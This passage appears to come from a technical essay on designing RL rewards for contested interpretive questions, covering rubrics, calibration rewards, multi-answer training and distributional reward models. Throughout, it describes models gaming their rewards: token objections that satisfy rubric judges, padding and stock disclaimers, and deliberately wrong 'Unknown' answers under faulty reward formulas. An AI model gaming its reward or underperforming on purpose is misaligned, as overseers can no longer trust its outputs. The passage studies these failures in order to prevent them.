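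The earlier reasoning rubric gives full marks to a careful argument for either A or B. Under the formula for training with a penalty, equal rewards leave the ratio between two answers unchanged, so a model that starts with two arguments for A to every one for B will keep that ratio. Equal rewards therefore preserve B, but they can't restore it if an earlier stage of training has already removed it. They also depend on a neutral judge. If the judge gives B's arguments eight points out of ten and A's arguments ten, the rewards are 0.8 and 1. The formula multiplies the reward by β, so with β at 10 the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of e^(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4, from 2:1 to about 15:1.

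The rubric also brings B into answers that favour A, because two of its criteria require the best evidence against the favoured reading and an explanation of why that reading still holds.

### Meeting the criteria without doing the work

A model could try to meet those two criteria by arguing for A and adding only, "Some may read 'in principle' differently, but legal's reply was clear enough." This sentence mentions an objection and dismisses it without giving any reason to hold B. If the judge accepts such sentences, training will make them more common.

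Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often judges give credit of this kind. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three frontier models check the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent.

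Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both to train their models and to grade them on HealthBench. Some of their 31 percent gain may therefore come from responses that exploit this judge's mistakes. Their multiple-choice result is less open to that objection.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 33 percent, the criterion required two things and the response provided only one. In 21 percent, the response was merely on the right topic. In 17 percent, it made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification, much as the token objection leaves out the reason for B. Both judges made these mistakes in almost the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

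A better judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was on whether the response contained particular content. The model learned to write longer responses with more claims, and could earn safety points by adding standard disclaimers.

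The wording of a criterion can cause similar problems. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports that criteria phrased as "mentions in some way" reward passing mentions and hedges. Responses could also avoid a penalty by attributing a recommendation to other clinicians. In the payment case, a model might write that "some colleagues regard the reply as a refusal", which mentions D without asserting it.

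Rubrics can reward unfounded certainty. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence wasn't enough to answer the question, but an AI-written rubric gave a false, definite answer 64 more points than an honest one. One example doesn't show how common this is.

Most of this evidence comes from medicine and science, so applying it to counterarguments is an inference, but it suggests some precautions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that with a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria so that a response earns credit for the group only if it meets every criterion in it. In the reasoning rubric, a lenient judge might give the token objection two points for evidence against A. If those points were grouped with the two for answering the objection, the model would have to both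 state the case for B and respond to it to earn any of the four.

Another precaution is to check whether the response tells the reader anything about B. *MetaRubric* (2026) adds a multiple-choice quiz to the reward. A second model answers the questions using the response, and the quiz includes only questions that the model can't answer without it. A quiz on the payment answer could ask what legal may have held back by writing "in principle", which the token objection wouldn't help anyone answer.

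The total score can hide a decline in one quality. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some parts of the rubric score fell during training while the total rose, partly because training favoured qualities covered by many criteria. They address this by comparing responses on each quality separately, which could stop ten easy criteria about dates and quotations from outweighing one about the case for B.

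The developer should also have a second judge check whether the model is exploiting the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the responses every 20 training steps, and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. If that share rises for the criteria about counterarguments, the developer can stop training and read the answers before the model starts adding token objections routinely.

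### Rewarding honest confidence

Even a good rubric may leave the model overconfident, because it can reward the argument for A without checking how sure the model claims to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR) to deal with this. The model gives one answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If "correct" is 1 when the answer matches the reference and 0 when it doesn't, then

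reward = correct − (q − correct)²

The part after the minus sign is a Brier score, so the model does best by stating the confidence it has. If an answer matches the reference with probability p, its average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p. The first is largest for the answer most likely to match. If a randomly chosen reader sets the reference for the payment question, the averages are:

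| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.20 |
| A | 60% | 0.36 |
| B | 30% | 0.09 |
| C | 10% | 0.01 |

RLCR removes the incentive to claim certainty, but the model still earns the most reward by answering A every time. The auditor would learn that about four readers in ten disagree, but not what they think. RLCR has the model analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, so B may appear in that analysis. But the reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so the analysis could be poor as long as the confidence is right.

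With the majority label as the reference, the best confidence in A would again be 100 percent.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. A model trained only for correctness was right 63.0 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1 percent and calibration error was 0.03. On mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

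The benefit partly carried over to six other question sets. The average calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness, and 0.21 after RLCR, which is still large. All these questions had one right answer, so the experiments don't show whether a model would learn to estimate how auditors and lawyers divide.

Small changes to the formula can make a model answer wrongly on purpose, as *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose the developer replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score. Answering A with an honest confidence of 60 percent now earns −0.07 on average. Answering D with a confidence close to zero earns about 0, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence reflects that. Counting the Brier score twice creates the same incentive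 whenever fewer than half the readers choose the most popular reading.

Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a small model on HotpotQA questions with missing sources. The figures are the percentages of correct answers:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Brier score counted twice | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
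| Logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Under the faulty rewards, models sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The relative losses were largest on hard questions, where even the best answer had a low chance of matching. The best answer to a contested question also has a low chance of matching when it is scored against one random reader, so the exact reward formula matters more there than in ordinary factual training.

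### Rewarding a list of answers

To keep B and C in the answer, the developer can ask for them. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to list K different answers in one response. The basic reward is the number of listed answers that appear in the set of correct ones. A second version also asks for a confidence q in each answer and subtracts the average Brier score:

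reward = number correct − (1/K) × sum of (q − correct)²

Suppose K is 3, the model lists readings A, B and C, and the chances that a randomly chosen reader favours them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the reference set contains all three and each counts as correct, the best confidence for each is 1. Those confidences earn the full reward of 3, while 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 earn only 2.51. A confidence of 1 then means that the reading is defensible, but doesn't show whether it is the most likely. If the reference is instead the reading that one randomly chosen reader favours, the best confidences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

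| What counts as correct | Best confidences for A, B and C | What they mean |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading in the reference set | 100%, 100%, 100% | Each reading is defensible |
| The favourite of a random reader | 60%, 30%, 10% | How readers divide |
| The majority label | 100%, 0%, 0% | Which reading most readers favour |

An auditor could use the first two kinds of figure together. The developer could ask for both and score each against its own reference, although the experiments didn't include this.

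Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on three datasets, with K set to 3. DDXPlus gives a patient's symptoms and history and asks for plausible diagnoses. HotpotQA again had missing paragraphs and one correct answer per question. MBPP contains short programming tasks that different programs can solve. For comparison, a model trained to give one answer responded three times to each question. The results without stated confidences were:

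| Dataset | Correct answers per set of three, single-answer training | The same, multi-answer training | Accuracy of one answer, single-answer training | Accuracy of the first answer, multi-answer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.62 | 0.79 | 50% | 42% |
| HotpotQA | 0.17 | 0.27 | 19% | 19% |
| MBPP | 0.98 | 1.35 | 29% | 49% |

The lists contained more correct answers on all three datasets, and on DDXPlus they used a little over half as many tokens as three separate responses. However, the first diagnosis in each list was less accurate. In the version with stated confidences, it was correct 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the single-answer model.

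Multi-answer training may not have caused this drop. When the researchers prompted the single-answer model for three diagnoses, the first was also right only 42 percent of the time. Fitting three diagnoses into one response may be harder than working out one. The reward also gives no credit for putting the best answer first, so a developer who needs a reliable recommendation could add a bonus for that.

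On HotpotQA, the model's stated confidences tended to add up to 100 percent, although fewer than 30 percent of its lists contained the correct answer. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 under ordinary RLCR. A model interpreting the payment messages might likewise divide all its confidence between A and B, leaving none for a reading it hadn't considered.

A longer list also doesn't guarantee different ideas. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing only in how they store the text. Puri and colleagues compared the structure of the code, so these two counted as different. A grader comparing readings would have to recognise that "legal cleared the payment" and "legal's reply satisfied the condition" both express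 reading A.

The number of readings the model must list, K, also affects which ones it includes. If K is 2 and the reference is a random reader, the model scores best by listing A and B and leaving out C. If K is 4, it has to add D or invent a reading. The developer could instead let the model choose how many readings to list and deduct points for each indefensible one.

### Rewarding several viewpoints

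A list of short answers gives the auditor little to read. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, 2026) trained models to explain several viewpoints and then summarise them in ordinary prose. Their reward combines how well a response covers a list of reference viewpoints with its *uniqueness*, the number of distinct viewpoints in the response divided by the total number it lists.

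Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, uniqueness up to 0.3 and correct format up to 0.2. To calculate coverage, a small language model measures how similar each listed viewpoint is to each reference viewpoint. Each reference can match only one listed viewpoint, so a response can't earn credit for three viewpoints by rewording one.

Their results show that uniqueness needs some weight in the reward, but not too much. Without that weight, responses kept getting longer as the model padded its list to raise coverage. When uniqueness had the same weight as coverage, the score on a separate test of how well responses expressed the reference viewpoints fell from 54.6 to 43.7 for questions with five viewpoints.

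An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the chosen weights averaged 47.2 on this test. The original model averaged 27.3 when only prompted for several viewpoints, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with a prompt. However, the training and test questions came from the same collection, in which a machine had written the viewpoints and people had reviewed them, so the trained model may have learned how that collection phrases its viewpoints. On a version of the Overton benchmark described earlier, training raised the model's score from 0.337 to 0.428, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441.

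An AI judge scores answers on the benchmark by estimating how well each one represents people's views. If the judge considers one user at a time, it may prefer an answer that takes only that user's side. In the study of political answers by Stray and colleagues, each side approved of answers arguing its own case slightly more than of balanced ones. A developer who uses such ratings as a reward should therefore combine ratings from people with different views before scoring an answer.

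The larger problem for interpretive questions is that the reward doesn't test whether a viewpoint is valid. A response that lists A, B, C and the invalid D gets the same full scores for coverage and uniqueness as one that lists only A, B and C. The similarity measure might even count D as a match for B, since both conclude that the manager did not authorise the payment. The reward also doesn't check how much support each viewpoint has, so a model can earn full marks while presenting C as equal to A. A developer would have to add a deduction for D and a score for the reader shares that a response states.

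### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

The four approaches so far change what earns a reward. Another approach keeps preference training but changes the reward model, which normally gives each answer a single score. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores. It refines random noise step by step into a score for the answer. Repeating this, 32 times in their main tests, produces a spread of scores that can have several peaks.

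People often disagree about how helpful a response is. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, several people rated the helpfulness of the same response from 0 to 4. The highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on 43 percent of responses, and 24 percent received both low and high ratings.

Scores would have to move by 0.80 points on average to turn the predicted distribution for helpfulness into the human one, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response. The model predicted several separate groups of scores for 63 percent of responses that had both low and high ratings. But it also did so for 38 percent of responses whose ratings were at most a point apart, so such a prediction is weak evidence that an answer is contested.

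For standard preference training, Wang and colleagues reduce the distribution to its mean, which discards most of the information they gained by using a distribution. Suppose six of the ten readers score a careful argument for B at five out of ten, and the other four score it at ten. All ten score a vague answer at seven. Both answers average seven, so training rewards them equally. A chatbot trained with this reward model scored slightly higher on one general test than one trained with a single-score model (74.8 versus 73.6), but that doesn't show that its answers included more defensible readings.

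Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, predict just two numbers for each answer, a mean r and a spread s. They start from a weakness of the Bradley–Terry model, which can express a split vote only by bringing two scores closer together. A five-to-five vote gives two answers the same score, whether raters found them interchangeable or half strongly preferred one and half the other.

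Adding a spread creates a new difficulty, because comparisons alone can't determine it. Their model predicts that raters will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged, so the same votes fit small spreads and large ones. The solution is to collect two more facts about each answer: how likely it is to pass a low standard of quality and a higher one.

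If the low standard is at 0 and the high one is at 1, an answer with an 84 percent chance of passing the first and a 50 percent chance of passing the second has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 69 and 50 percent, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. In the experiments, other reward models or AI judges supplied these quality labels, so the estimated spread may reflect their judgements as well as human disagreement. A single mean and spread also can't represent two separate groups of readers. For the argument for B, the model's peak would be near seven, a score that no reader gave.

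Knowing the spread can hurt B if the developer treats spread as a risk. Wang and colleagues ranked answers by their mean score minus 0.4 times the spread. This rule would lower the argument for B from 7 to about 6.0 and leave the vague answer at 7. It slightly improved the choice of answers on general benchmarks. Fang and colleagues also got better results by penalising spread, but they measured success with another reward model that gives single scores, so their test couldn't show whether the penalty had removed good minority readings.

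A better use of the scores would be to reward two answers as a pair. Suppose six readers give the argument for A ten points and the argument for B five, and the other four do the reverse. If only each reader's higher score counts, two arguments for A average eight points, while one argument for each reading averages ten. This reward would encourage the model to keep both readings, but nobody has tested it here, and it requires knowing which reader gave which score, which a separate score distribution for each answer doesn't show.

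### Choosing a reward

For the auditor's question, a reasonable starting point is the rubric for arguments, with a separate Brier score for stated reader shares. The rubric makes the model explain B, and the Brier score stops it from presenting B as either negligible or equal to A. If B has already disappeared from the model's answers, the developer can first train it to list several readings. Other purposes, and other kinds of data, call for different choices:

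| Reward | Data needed | Best suited to | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric for arguments | A reference set, a rubric and a tested judge | Analysis that has to reach a conclusion | The model adds token objections |
| One answer with a confidence | One randomly chosen reader's favourite per question | Short answers that should signal disagreement | B and C disappear from the answer |
| Several answers, all defensible readings correct | A reference set | Listing possibilities for someone to investigate | The confidences don't show which reading is most likely |
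| Several answers, one reader's favourite correct | One randomly chosen reader's favourite per question | Estimating how readers divide | Rare readings earn little, and popular mistakes earn credit |
| Coverage of viewpoints | A list of viewpoints for each question | Surveys of a public debate | Indefensible views cost nothing, and all views may look equal |
| Predicted spread of scores | Several separate ratings per answer | Finding contested answers to send to people | Averaging the scores before training hides the disagreement |
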